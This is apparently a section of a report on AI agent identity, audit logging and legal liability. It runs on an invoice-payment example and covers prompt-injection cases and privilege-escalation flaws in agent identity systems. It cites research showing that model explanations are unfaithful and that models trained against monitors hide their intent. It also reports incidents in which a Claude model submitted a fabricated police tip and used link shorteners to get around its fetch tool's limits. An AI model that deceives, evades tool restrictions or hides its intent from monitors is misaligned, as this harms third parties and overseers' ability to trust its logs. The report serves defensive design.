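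OpenAI's example of a coding agent shows why the remote system needs rules too. A developer asks the agent to fix a bug, and text in the repository instructs it to install an unapproved software package and disable a security test. A sandbox may well let the agent do both, since it has to change project files to fix the bug. OpenAI would have repository policies block the unsafe change and let the agent propose a fix but not merge it. The repository can't apply a separate rule to an agent that uses the developer's login, but it could require a second person's approval for every change.

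A user can stop a local agent by closing the program. Revoking its Salesforce access is more awkward because the salesperson's command-line tool uses the same token.

### How widely companies use agent identities

In *Agent ID Administrator scope overreach*, the security company Silverfort reports finding agent identities in slightly more than half of its customers' Entra directories. Almost half of the directories with agent identities had more than 100. These figures come from real systems, so they are better evidence than a survey of what managers say they use. But companies that buy identity security are probably not typical, and a directory may contain agents that nobody uses. According to Microsoft, one of its products gives every agent an identity, and a preview version of another can create identities automatically. Few of Silverfort's customers had assigned anyone the role Microsoft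 created for managing agents.

Vercel, which operates a gateway between applications and AI models, reports that requests involving tool calls grew from 31.6% of the gateway's tokens in October 2025 to 58.9% in April 2026. Agents evidently account for much more of its traffic than they did, but the data doesn't show whose identity they use or how many have narrower permissions than the people they work for.

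### Flaws in the identity systems

The role for managing agents, Agent ID Administrator, had a serious flaw. Anyone with the role could become the owner of service principals that had nothing to do with AI, add a new secret to one, and sign in as it. Silverfort's researchers demonstrated this by taking over a service principal with Global Administrator rights, which control the whole directory. About 99% of the customers had at least one privileged service principal that an attacker could have targeted. Silverfort found the flaw on 24 February 2026, and Microsoft had fixed it everywhere by 9 April. Thailand's computer emergency team, ThaiCERT, also warned in *Vulnerability in Microsoft Entra Agent ID Could Lead to Privilege Escalation* (2026) that an attacker could take over a company's whole directory.

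Microsoft had built agent identities on an existing type of account, and Silverfort believes that the permission to manage agents unintentionally applied to other accounts of that type. The attack didn't involve an AI agent. A company that gives agents identities also adds a new administrative system that attackers can target.

At AWS, the problem was a starter toolkit that automatically sets up an agent and its permissions. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that the toolkit's default permissions let each agent read every other agent's memory in the same AWS account, download any agent's software and run any other agent. An attacker needed a memory's identifier to read it, but the researchers found that identifier inside the downloaded software. In the payments office, someone who hijacked a travel-booking agent could have used this access to plant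 a false bank account in the invoice agent's memory. The invoice agent's separate identity would not have prevented this, because the travel-booking agent's permissions covered that memory.

Unit 42 reported the problem in November 2025. AWS added a warning to its documentation and told Unit 42 that the automatically created roles "should never be used in a production system". That is sound advice, but people use starter toolkits because they don't want to write permissions by hand, and a temporary setup can easily end up in production.

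Unit 42 found a similar fault at Google. The default account behind deployed agents had excessive permissions, and researchers could extract its credentials. An agent with its own identity doesn't run under that account, but developers have to select this setting, according to Google Cloud's *Use Agent Identity with Agent Runtime*. The guide also describes a sample policy as preventing agents from creating or deleting storage buckets, which are containers for files. The policy actually blocks them from deleting buckets and creating roles, so the description could mislead a careful administrator.

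### Object or actor

Entra comes closest to treating the agent as an accountable actor, because its tokens can identify both the agent and the user, and every agent must have a sponsor. Google also treats the agent mainly as an actor, giving it its own permissions and recording it in logs alongside the user. But Google does not require a sponsor, and much of what it adds to an ordinary service account protects the agent's credentials from theft, as recommended under the protected-object model.

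AgentCore also gives agents identities, but in the Salesforce example AWS treats the agent mainly as an object, a component that an attacker may have compromised and that data stores must not trust to enforce access. Local agents are also mainly objects, which their owners contain with a sandbox, if at all. MCP protects the connection between a client and a server, so it does little to model the agent as either an object or an actor.

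The marketing often overstates what the products do. Google Cloud's *What's new in IAM* advertises a "first-class principal type" for agents, but an agent on Agent Runtime gets it only if its developer selects it. Google's promise that an agent can never access a user's raw credentials applies only in combination with two other Google products. AWS's terminology guide describes agents as authenticating "as themselves rather than impersonating users", but AWS's *Features of AgentCore Identity* lists support for an "impersonation flow", in which access depends on the credentials the agent has received.

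Microsoft likewise urges companies to treat every agent as a "first-class principal". It warns that teams often can't say whether an agent acted under its own identity or a user's, and that investigations stall as a result. Entra can record which identity an agent used, but its audit logs don't distinguish agents from other accounts by default. An agent appears as a service principal, like other software, or as a user if it has a user account. To find out whether an AI agent made a change, an investigator has to take the account's identifier from the log and look it up separately.

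## What the logs must show

Once investigators establish that an account belongs to an AI agent, they need to find out what the agent did and why. How much they can learn depends on what the company chose to record. A company that treats the agent as a protected object will keep different records from one that treats it as an accountable actor.

A company that treats the agent as a protected object keeps an integrity record to detect tampering. It covers the model's inputs and their sources, which versions of the model and tools were running, and every change to memory. A company that treats the agent as an accountable actor keeps an action record of who did what, for whom, under which task grant and with what effect.

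Published advice tends to cover the action record more fully than the integrity record. Of the six items on OpenAI's minimum list, four belong to the action record: the party, agent and task; the tool action and its destination; approvals and policy decisions; and the result. Another links the agent's logs to the company's other security logs. Only the item on "relevant context and policy" relates to the integrity record, and the list doesn't mention memory or software versions. Elsewhere, OpenAI recommends a bill of materials for each agent, which documents the software behind it.

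### A sample record

Suppose the invoice agent pays a printer $1,180 for bill 318, and the money goes to a fraudster's account. A full record might look like this:

| Record | Field | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| **Action** | Represented party | clerk@example.com |
| | Agent | invoice-agent, copy 7 |
| | Task grant | Task 8841: pay the printer's bill 318, up to $1,200, by 17:00 |
| | Action | Pay $1,180 to the account ending 4471 |
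| | Decision | Allowed, because the finance manager approved bill 318 on 2 December |
| | Effect | Money sent at 14:32:09, bank reference 70215 |
| **Integrity** | Software | Versions of the model, harness, instructions and payment tool |
| | Inputs | The clerk's request; revision 92 of the approved-bills list; email 5520, from outside |
| | Memory read | Note 55, "printer has changed banks", saved on 11 November from email 4907, from outside |
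| | Memory written | None |
| | Previous record | A digest, used to detect editing |

Nothing in the action record looks wrong. A clerk assigned the task, a manager had approved the bill, and the amount was under the limit. The fraud is visible only in the memory the agent read.

| Question | Action record alone | Integrity record alone |
|---|---|---|
| **Who assigned the payment?** | The clerk | No answer |
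| **Did the grant cover the amount?** | Yes | No answer |
| **Has the money left the company?** | Yes, at 14:32:09 | No answer |
| **Where did the account number come from?** | No answer | A note saved from an outside email |
| **Which other payments are at risk?** | No answer | Any made after the agent read note 55 |

If the company had only the action record, it might recover the money but leave note 55 in place, and the next payment to the printer would go to the same fraudster. If it had only the integrity record, it could delete the note but wouldn't know whom to question or which transfer to ask the bank to reverse.

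No single program can observe all of this. OpenAI divides the logging among three sources. An access gateway records what the agent attempted and with what authority, the machine records the state of the software at the time, and the harness records which credentials were used and for what purpose. The payment service has to report the outcome, because a payment it blocked and one it completed can look the same from the harness. A shared task number lets investigators match the records.

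The agent shouldn't write the record, since a hijacked agent could write a false one. Booth and colleagues ask how to ensure that agents log their actions and intent in a "tamper-proof and verifiable manner". Part of the answer is to leave the logging to software the agent can't edit. This is harder on a laptop, where the agent can often change any file the owner can.

### Detecting an edited log

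A common way to expose editing is to chain the records together. For each record *rₙ*, the logging software computes a digest *hₙ* from that record and the digest before it:

*hₙ* = *H*(*rₙ*, *hₙ₋₁*)

Here *H* is a function that turns any input into a short code, and nobody can feasibly find a different input with the same code. If an intruder changes the account number in record 500, digest 500 no longer matches, and neither does any later digest.

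An intruder who controls the logging software can recompute every digest from record 500 onwards. The company therefore has to send the latest digest to a separate system at intervals. If it does so every hour, the intruder can rewrite at most the last hour of records without detection. The chain still can't reveal an event that no software recorded.

Mallah (2026) wrote *NIST RFI Response* for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from AI. He argues that agent logs should be both tamper-evident and open to the user. He finds that consumer products mostly lack such logs, and attributes this to a failure to build them rather than to any technical barrier. He would also log messages between agents, because an investigator might otherwise be unable to trace work that one agent hands to another.

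### What a signature proves

A digital signature can show an outsider that a record is genuine. The signer combines the message with a private key to produce a code, which anyone with the matching public key can check. If the check succeeds, somebody or something with access to the private key signed exactly this message. Security engineers hope this will provide non-repudiation, meaning that the signer can't credibly deny having signed.

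If the invoice agent signed its request to pay $1,180, the signature wouldn't prove that the agent's own software made the request, because a thief with a copy of the key could have produced an identical one. It also wouldn't prove which model was running. Ramil and colleagues describe an operator who registers a valid identifier, builds a good reputation and then secretly swaps in a malicious model.

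Their remedy is to tie the identifier to a digest of the model and to a "behavioural fingerprint", which compares how the agent performs with how its declared model should perform. They prove that this detects tampering, given certain assumptions about the cryptography and the system. This method would be difficult to apply in the payments office. A company that rents its model never sees the weights, so it can't compute their digest. An agent's behaviour also varies with its inputs, so a mismatch might only mean that suppliers have changed their invoice format.

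The clerk could also sign the task grant. Ramil and colleagues list an owner disowning an agent's actions as a threat. The clerk's signature is good evidence against "I never asked the agent to pay this bill", but no evidence against "I never asked it to pay that account", because the grant didn't name an account.

Even a full set of valid signatures wouldn't rule out that someone had manipulated the agent. The agent had read a false note before it signed, and it would have signed the same way after reading a true one. Signatures protect a record from later changes, but the record may already have been false when the agent signed it.

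### The agent's own explanation

Harness logs often include the model's explanations of what it is doing. In the sample case, the agent might have written "Paying bill 318 to the printer's current account". An investigator could easily take this to mean that the agent had checked the account.

Experiments give good reasons to doubt models' explanations of their own answers. Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, gave models multiple-choice questions with worked examples in which the correct answer was always "(A)". The models then chose (A) more often, even when it was wrong. Their explanations almost never mentioned the pattern and instead gave plausible arguments for the wrong answer.

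*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar test on models trained to reason at length before answering. The researchers added hints to the questions. When a model used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%.

Both models are now old, and quiz questions with hints aren't much like office work. Anthropic's replays of this year's hacking incidents are closer to real use, and there too Claude Mythos 5's written doubts about the simulation were a poor predictor of whether it would attack.

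A model's written reasoning still has some value as evidence. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga et al., OpenAI, 2025) found that a monitor caught much more cheating when it could read a model's reasoning than when it saw only the model's actions. But when the researchers trained a model to avoid reasoning that the monitor would flag, it learned to hide its intent and kept cheating. The value of this evidence therefore depends on how the provider trained the model, which the deployer usually can't check. Many providers also give customers only a summary of the reasoning.

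An investigator gets a strong lead from an admission such as "I'll split this payment to get under the limit", but learns almost nothing from an innocent explanation such as "paying as instructed". Mallah wants logs to capture how an agent broke down its goal and what plans it considered. These are easier to use than the agent's stated reasons because an investigator can compare them with the tool calls that followed.

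Replaying the payment gives better evidence of cause. The investigator runs the agent with simulated tools, 20 times with note 55 and 20 times without it. If the agent pays the account ending 4471 every time with the note and never without it, the note caused the payment, whatever the agent wrote. The investigator can do this only if the company kept the integrity record and can still get the same version of the model. Providers retire old versions, so that version may no longer be available.

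### The false tip in Philadelphia

Records are also useless until somebody looks at them. On 18 July 2026, an Anthropic model sent Philadelphia police a made-up tip about an unsolved homicide. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the model, Claude Haiku 4.5, had been assigned to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. It reached a police site that collects tips from the public and filled in the form as though it were a witness.

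Nobody had hijacked the agent that sent the false tip, and it had broken no explicit rule. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the agent's instructions ruled out logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but didn't rule out submitting forms. A search of the logs for forbidden logins or purchases would have missed the tip.

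The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) gives the dates, as relayed by the police:

| Date | Event | Days since the tip |
|---|---|---|
| **18 July** | The model submits the tip, which ends up marked as spam | 0 |
| **28 September** | Anthropic discovers it | 72 |
| **7 October** | Anthropic alerts the police | 81 |
| **8 October** | The two sides meet | 82 |

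The police called the delay "unacceptable". Most of it passed before Anthropic knew about the tip, so a faster process for notifying victims could have shortened it by at most nine days.

The police and Anthropic each had part of the evidence all along. The police had the text of the tip in their records, but no sign that software had written it. They did not know about the tip until Anthropic contacted them. Anthropic had run the test but had not noticed what one run had done. The false tip did little damage because it never reached investigators. But if an invoice agent went unnoticed for 81 days, the company would probably have little chance of getting its money back.

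Anthropic's earlier hacking incidents show that even a deliberate search can miss incidents. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet, and found three incidents. It had used an AI agent to search for the relevant transcripts, and the agent missed some. Anthropic found the missed transcripts only in August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. They included a fourth incident, from January. Claude did not try to conceal evidence in any of these incidents, so an agent that did could be much harder to detect.

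The log's destination field also needs to record the address that a web request finally reached. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude using link-shortening services to get around limits in the tool it used to fetch web pages. A log that kept only the address the agent requested would show the shortening service but not the page behind it.

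### Identifiers and incident reports

The police might have traced the tip at once if it had carried a label naming the agent and its operator. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) proposes such labels, along with real-time monitoring and activity logs. A label would show that an AI agent was involved in an interaction, and could link to details such as who deployed it. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan and colleagues, 2024) argues for identifying each running copy of a system, so that an investigator could find the one involved in an incident.

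Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) extended the idea in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*. Their proposals include ways to bind an agent to a legally recognised person or company, report incidents and reverse an agent's actions. Later designs, including those by South and colleagues and by Ramil and colleagues, add cryptographic proof. Mallah would require every action to be traceable to a responsible person or organisation.

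In Philadelphia, nobody followed up a tip in the spam folder, so an identifier would have helped only if the police website had checked for one. It could then have rejected tips from agents automatically. But dishonest operators won't give their agents identifiers, and a website can't treat a missing identifier as proof that a visitor is human. Identifiers are therefore most useful for tracing the mistakes of companies that are willing to be found. Those mistakes are common enough to make identifiers worthwhile.

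An incident report also has to contain evidence that helps distinguish between possible causes. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sorts the causes of incidents into three groups: the system, such as its training; the context, such as a prompt injection; and the agent's "cognition", such as a misunderstood request. To tell these apart, the paper recommends giving investigators activity logs, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about its tools. A record of the agent's actions alone would rarely be enough to distinguish a prompt injection from a misunderstanding.

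Companies have reasons to publish less than that. Anthropic withheld the names of the organisations affected by its models, partly at the organisations' request, and left out details that might expose weaknesses in their systems. But it notified each government agency involved and briefed the White House. Confidential reports can include the withheld information, but other companies can't learn from them.

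### Logging duties in the EU AI Act

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires "high-risk" AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use. Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other laws provide otherwise.

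These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as screening job applicants or judging creditworthiness. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025, moves that date to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices, it moves the date from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

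The invoice agent would probably not count as high-risk, because paying suppliers isn't on the list. A company that used the same agent to rank applicants for a clerk's post would have to keep logs.

Article 12 mostly specifies the purpose of logs and lets the provider choose the fields. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as finding a face in a crowd. Logs for these systems must include the time of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result. That list combines parts of an integrity record and an action record and would be a sensible starting point for agents. For most other systems, a provider could arguably comply without recording which task grant an agent used or what was in its memory.

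Six months may also be too short a time to keep logs. Anthropic found its January incident in August, and it could not have done so if it had deleted its transcripts after six months.

The Act separately requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, normally within 15 days of becoming aware of them. A similar deadline would not have sped up the police case, because the 72 days before Anthropic knew would not have counted, and Anthropic took nine days after that.

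### Storage, privacy and secrets

Full records need little storage but take a lot of work to read. Suppose the invoice agent handles 10,000 payments a month, each taking 50 steps, and the text it works with grows steadily during each payment to 40,000 tokens, or about 160 kilobytes. If the harness saves the model's whole input at every step, the average input is 80 kilobytes, so each payment produces 4 megabytes and a month produces 40 gigabytes. If it saves only the text added at each step, a month produces 1.6 gigabytes, and either amount would fit on an ordinary laptop.

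Each payment would still leave about 30,000 words of logs, which take two hours to read at 250 words a minute. Reading the month's logs would take 20,000 hours. Companies therefore need software to choose which logs people read. Anthropic's first search shows the risk of relying on one method.

The loss of privacy is harder to reduce. The agent's inputs contain suppliers' bank details, private messages and everything the clerk asks for, so a complete log is also a detailed record of the clerk's working day. OpenAI advises companies to keep references and details of decisions while minimising or redacting private content. Mallah accepts that privacy should shape how companies monitor agents, but not that it is a reason to avoid monitoring. The two positions are partly compatible, but investigators can't know in advance which email will matter. If the company had redacted email 4907, nobody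 could check what the fraudster wrote.

A company can keep the sensitive text in a separate, encrypted store and put only a digest of it in the log. Most investigators would see the digest, and a few could open the text when they had a reason to. To delete one person's data, the company could destroy the encryption key for that text without breaking the chain of records. But an ordinary digest doesn't hide a short value. There are only 100 million possible eight-digit account numbers, for example, and a computer can try them all in seconds to find the one that matches. To prevent this, the company has to use a secret key when it calculates the digest and store that key somewhere else.

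Passwords and access tokens should never enter the log. A tool may print one in an error message, and the harness will save it along with everything else. Anyone allowed to read the log could then use the credential, including people the company would never let make a payment. The logging software should remove known secrets before it writes an entry, and short-lived tokens limit the damage when it misses one.

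The log also preserves any instructions that an attacker planted. OpenAI suggests that agents can help investigate incidents, which makes sense when people can't read everything. But an investigating agent that opens email 4907 reads the same hostile text that fooled the invoice agent, and it may have access to the whole company's logs. It should not be able to send data outside the company or change the records it reads.

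## Who is liable under existing law

Courts in the United States, Canada and the European Union treat an AI agent as a thing. It owns nothing and nobody can sue it, so a person or a company has to bear the loss when it makes a bad payment.

Suppose a company's invoice agent sends $40,000 to the wrong account. A fraudster may have hijacked the agent through instructions planted in an email and taken the money, or the agent may have confused two suppliers with similar names and paid the wrong one. In both cases the company initially bears the loss, and its lawyers look for someone else to recover it from.

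| Claim | Against whom | What the company must prove | What a hijacking changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Return of the money** | Whoever received it | The payment was a mistake or the result of fraud | The recipient is a criminal who may have vanished |
| **Breach of contract** | The provider, or the firm that built the harness | The firm broke a promise in its contract | The promise that matters concerns security, not accuracy |
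| **Negligence** | The same firms | They took too little care, and this caused the loss | They can blame the attacker, unless the attack was foreseeable |
| **Product liability** | The manufacturer | The claim fails, because this law rarely covers a business's lost money | Nothing |
| **Unauthorized computer access** | The attacker | A person intentionally entered a computer without permission | Without a hijacking, there is no attacker to sue |

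### Where the loss starts

Paying the wrong account doesn't settle a debt, so the company still owes the supplier $40,000. The supplier may have to share the loss if its own carelessness helped the fraudster. In *Beau Townsend Ford v. Don Hinds Ford* (2018), a hacker got into a car dealer's email and sent false payment instructions to another dealer that was buying 20 vehicles. A US appeals court sent the case back to the trial court to decide which dealer could better have prevented the fraud. If the company's agent accepts new account details without checking them, the supplier has a strong argument that the company was better able to prevent the fraud.

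The bank is rarely liable. Under Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, the state law on business wire transfers, a bank can usually charge its customer for a payment if it acted in good faith and followed a reasonable security procedure the two had agreed on. The agent's request carries genuine credentials, so it will normally pass that procedure. The bank may also rely on the account number alone if it doesn't know that the name and number belong to different people.

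The payer is more likely to recover the money from the recipient when nobody hijacked the agent. A supplier who receives $40,000 by mistake normally has to return it. A fraudster also owes the money, but has probably emptied the account.

### Contracts that software makes

An agent can also cost the company money by agreeing to a contract. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which every US state except New York has adopted, defines an "electronic agent" as a program that acts without a person reviewing each step. Under the act, such a program can form a contract even if nobody knew of the deal or read its terms. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 also protects these contracts, as long as the program's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound".

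The official comments to the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999 treat an electronic agent as a tool whose user is responsible for the results. The drafters foresaw that software might one day act autonomously, and left courts to adapt the definition of "electronic agent" if it did.

On this approach, the agent that renews the document-signing subscription has probably committed the company to another year. Even if the company's task grant covered only approved bills, the vendor never saw it. The vendor received an order from a customer's usual account, and courts tend to protect people who reasonably rely on appearances.

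Under the uniform act, an individual who makes an error while dealing with a company's electronic agent can cancel the transaction if the software gave no chance to correct the error and the individual acts promptly. The act gives less relief to the company. If its own agent makes the error, the company has to rely on the general law of mistake.

Liability under existing law often depends on what the parties knew, which is hard to establish when computer programs made the deal on both sides. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), trading programs on a Singapore currency exchange made deals at about 250 times the market rate after a fault. The Court of Appeal upheld the contracts. It reasoned that the programs did only what their code determined, so it considered the state of mind of the programmer who wrote the code. This approach works poorly for a language model, because no programmer decided how it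 would respond to a particular offer.

The question is harder when an agent is hijacked and the other party is honest. Suppose planted text causes the agent to order 500 printers from a seller unaware of the attack. The company will argue that the order was the attacker's act, and the seller will argue that the company chose the tool and gave it the power to spend. The comments to the uniform act favour the seller, but they were written for predictable software.

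The company's contract with its provider often matters most. Business software contracts commonly cap the supplier's liability, for instance at a year's fees. If the company pays $2,000 a month for the agent and its contract has such a cap, it can recover at most $24,000 and must bear the other $16,000 of the loss itself, even if it proves that the provider broke a promise.

### Negligence

In a negligence claim, the injured party must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, took less care than a reasonable person would, and so caused the harm. A court examines the care taken by the people who chose, configured and supervised the AI agent, not by the agent itself.

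Judge Learned Hand gave a well-known test for reasonable care in a 1947 case about a drifting barge. A precaution is reasonable if its burden *B* is less than the probability of harm *P* multiplied by the loss *L*:

*B* < *P* × *L*

Suppose suppliers change banks 100 times a year, and confirming each change by phone takes a clerk 15 minutes at $40 an hour, so the calls cost $1,000 a year. Suppose also that fraudsters send ten hostile invoices a year, each as likely to work as the average attack in the test, which succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol 2.87% of the time. The chance that at least one works is 1 − (1 − 0.0287)¹⁰, or about 25%. With $40,000 at stake, the expected loss is about $10,000, so skipping the calls looks careless. Courts make the same kind of comparison, though rarely with real numbers.

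Blaming the criminal may not work as a defense in this example. A third party's crime can relieve a careless defendant of liability, but usually not when the risk of that crime is what made the conduct careless. Public warnings about prompt injection from Britain's NCSC and OpenAI make it harder for a deployer to call an attack unforeseeable. A provider that gave such a warning can also argue that its customers knew the risk.

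In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Air Canada suggested to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal that the chatbot on its website was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, the chatbot told Moffatt that he could book a flight and claim the bereavement discount within 90 days. Another page on the site ruled out claims after travel, and the airline refused to pay.

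Tribunal member Christopher Rivers called this "a remarkable submission". Rivers found that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot's answers, and that it had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. Moffatt had reasonably relied on the answer and won about C$812, including interest and fees. Air Canada accepted the 2024 decision, so it is final. A small-claims tribunal's decisions don't bind other courts, and a chatbot that gives wrong information is simpler than an agent that moves money. But the reasoning applies easily to agents too, because it depends on who offered the software to the customer.

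California has written a similar rule into statute. Under Assembly Bill 316, in force since 1 January 2026, defendants who developed, modified or used an AI that allegedly caused harm may not argue in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute causation and foreseeability, or argue that somebody else was at fault.

The statute bars the defense that the agent decided by itself. This matters most when nobody hijacked the agent, which is when defendants would be most tempted to use that defense. After a hijacking, a deployer can still blame the attacker or a provider that ignored a known weakness. The statute alone doesn't make anyone liable, so the injured party still has to prove a lack of care.

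The economic loss rule may also prevent the company from suing its provider in negligence. In many US states, this rule generally requires a buyer who has lost only money to rely on the contract instead. It has exceptions, including some for false statements. If the rule applies, the $24,000 cap limits what the company can recover.

### The vendor as the employer's agent

A vendor may have more trouble avoiding liability when the law forbids a particular kind of decision. Workday sells software that screens job applicants. Derek Mobley, who is Black, is over 40, and has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs through it and got none. He submitted one application at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected less than an hour later. Mobley sued Workday, which replied that it was only a software vendor.

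In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* (N.D. Cal. 2024), Judge Rita Lin let a discrimination suit against Workday go ahead. Federal discrimination law defines "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer, and employers had allegedly delegated to Workday their traditional job of rejecting candidates. Her reasoning depended on the function they delegated, regardless of whether a person or a program carried it out. Lin was concerned that without this rule, nobody might be liable for intentional discrimination if a vendor secretly built a tool that screened out graduates of historically Black colleges, because the employers would not know and the vendor would not be an employer.

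The "agent" in this ruling is Workday, a company that can defend a lawsuit and pay damages, not its software, so the court didn't have to decide whether a program can be an agent. The court distinguished a tool that mechanically applies an employer's criteria from one that takes part in the decision. An AI agent that interprets invoices or applications fits more naturally in the second category.

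The later rulings have mostly gone against Workday. In March 2026, HR Dive reported, Lin held that job applicants can bring age discrimination claims based on a screening tool's unequal effects, without proving intent to discriminate. In June she let claims under California law proceed. *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, 2026) explains that under this law Workday is directly responsible for what it did on employers' behalf, whether or not its customers are also liable. In July the judge refused Workday an immediate appeal, according to Law360's case page, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. These rulings decide which claims may continue, and no court has yet found that the software discriminated.

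The effect is limited for the invoice agent because no statute treats the maker of payment software as the "payer". But if the company used the same agent to rank applicants for the clerk's job, both the company and the vendor could face a discrimination claim.

### Product liability

Product liability appeals to injured people because they don't have to prove carelessness. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, explicitly covers software, including AI systems. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. Older products stay under the 1985 directive, but a substantial modification, including one made by a software update, can bring a product under the new one.

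A claimant has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused damage. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts can consider its cybersecurity and its ability to keep learning after sale. If a manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence when a court orders it to, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely and technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove.

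None of this helps the payments office recover its missing $40,000, because only individuals can claim under the directive. They can claim only for death or injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, or the loss of data they don't use for work. US product liability is mostly state law, and the economic loss rule usually leads to the same result.

Suppose an agent controls a family's heating, and text planted in a calendar invitation makes it switch off the boiler in January, so the pipes burst. Under the directive, the manufacturer can't reduce what it owes by pointing to the attacker if a defect in the product also contributed. It also can't easily use the defence for defects that science could not have discovered, because this kind of attack, known as prompt injection, is well known in the industry. Its best reply would be that people aren't entitled to expect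 an agent nobody can hijack. If courts reject that reply, some agents may be too risky to sell for such jobs.

Now suppose nobody planted anything, and the agent switched off the boiler because the family told it to cut the heating bill. A defect is harder to prove, because the agent arguably did what the family asked. The family would have to convince a court that people are entitled to expect an agent to weigh a lower bill against the risk of burst pipes.

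The European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, in 2022. It covered fault-based claims, including those by businesses, and would have let courts presume in some cases that a defendant's fault had caused the AI's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year. An EU company that loses money because of an agent therefore has to rely on national contract and negligence law, which differs among the 27 member states.

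### Does the user's permission let an agent in?

Agents also cause legal trouble when they enter other companies' systems. A company that sues over such access under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US hacking statute, has to prove that the defendant intentionally accessed a computer without authorization, obtained information, and caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year.

Before 2026 the leading case was *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016). According to *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), a note by the law firm Jones Day, the rule is that a platform can withdraw a third party's access even if users willingly shared their passwords, and continued access after a cease-and-desist letter is unauthorized. Amazon relied on that rule against Perplexity, whose Comet browser includes an assistant that can shop for its user. In *Demand to Cease and Desist*,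 Amazon's lawyer, Kaba (2025), accused Perplexity of refusing to operate transparently in Amazon's store. Amazon sued in November 2025 and won a preliminary injunction in March 2026.

The Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals cancelled the injunction in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* on 4 August. Judge Smith (2026) described how the assistant works. The browser runs on the user's computer and fetches pages from Amazon. The assistant takes screenshots and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for the next step but never contact Amazon's servers.

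The CFAA punishes "whoever" accesses a computer, which means a person or a company. The court classed Perplexity's assistant as a tool and held that the user accessed Amazon with the tool's help, so Amazon was unlikely to prove that Perplexity had accessed anything. Because the CFAA is mainly a criminal law, the court also resolved doubts against liability. It worried that Amazon's reading could expose ordinary shoppers to prosecution for helping Perplexity.

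The court decided only who was accessing Amazon. It did not reach the question of authorization, so it did not decide whether a user's permission overrides a platform's refusal. News reports often describe the ruling more broadly, as permission for agents to shop on Amazon. The court expressly left open tort claims, cases with different facts about Perplexity's control of the assistant, and Amazon's power to regulate its customers through its terms of service.

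A provider might lose the same case if its agent ran on the provider's servers and contacted the website from there. In *Power Ventures*, the court assumed that Power itself accessed Facebook. Engineers may choose between a local and a remote harness for speed or cost, but their choice could determine whom a court treats as the intruder.

Amazon asked for a rehearing, arguing that the ruling weakened website owners' ability to set terms for agents entering secure systems (MediaPost, *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban*). A software trade association supported the request, complaining of "profound uncertainty" about when an agent's operator is responsible for the agent's actions (MLex, *Software group backs rehearing in Amazon case against Perplexity AI*, 2026). The court refused on 10 September, so the August ruling stands (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block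 Perplexity*, 2026).

Eleven days later Amazon filed an amended complaint and accused Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) describes a shift from hacking law to contract law. Amazon had also blocked Muse, Meta's new assistant, and told shoppers who used it that an unauthorized agent breached the conditions they had accepted. This approach exposes the customer most directly, since the customer agreed to the conditions and has an account to lose.

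The CFAA is a poor fit for cases where the invoice agent gets into a stranger's database. If the agent was hijacked, the attacker intended the access and the company didn't, so a court could treat the agent as the attacker's tool, much as a court treated Comet as the shopper's. If the agent wasn't hijacked, the victim may not find anyone who intended the access and would probably have to sue for negligence. The victim could also sue for trespass, but Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, note that such cases are rare and require evidence of actual or likely harm to the system. In 2000, eBay did use a trespass claim to stop a price-comparison company whose software made up about 1.5% of eBay's daily traffic.

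Perplexity and Workday both argued that they merely supplied software. The argument has worked so far for Perplexity but not for Workday, largely because courts read criminal laws narrowly and anti-discrimination laws broadly. So a provider can't infer from the Comet ruling that courts will always attribute its agent's actions to the user.

### Should platforms accept delegated access?

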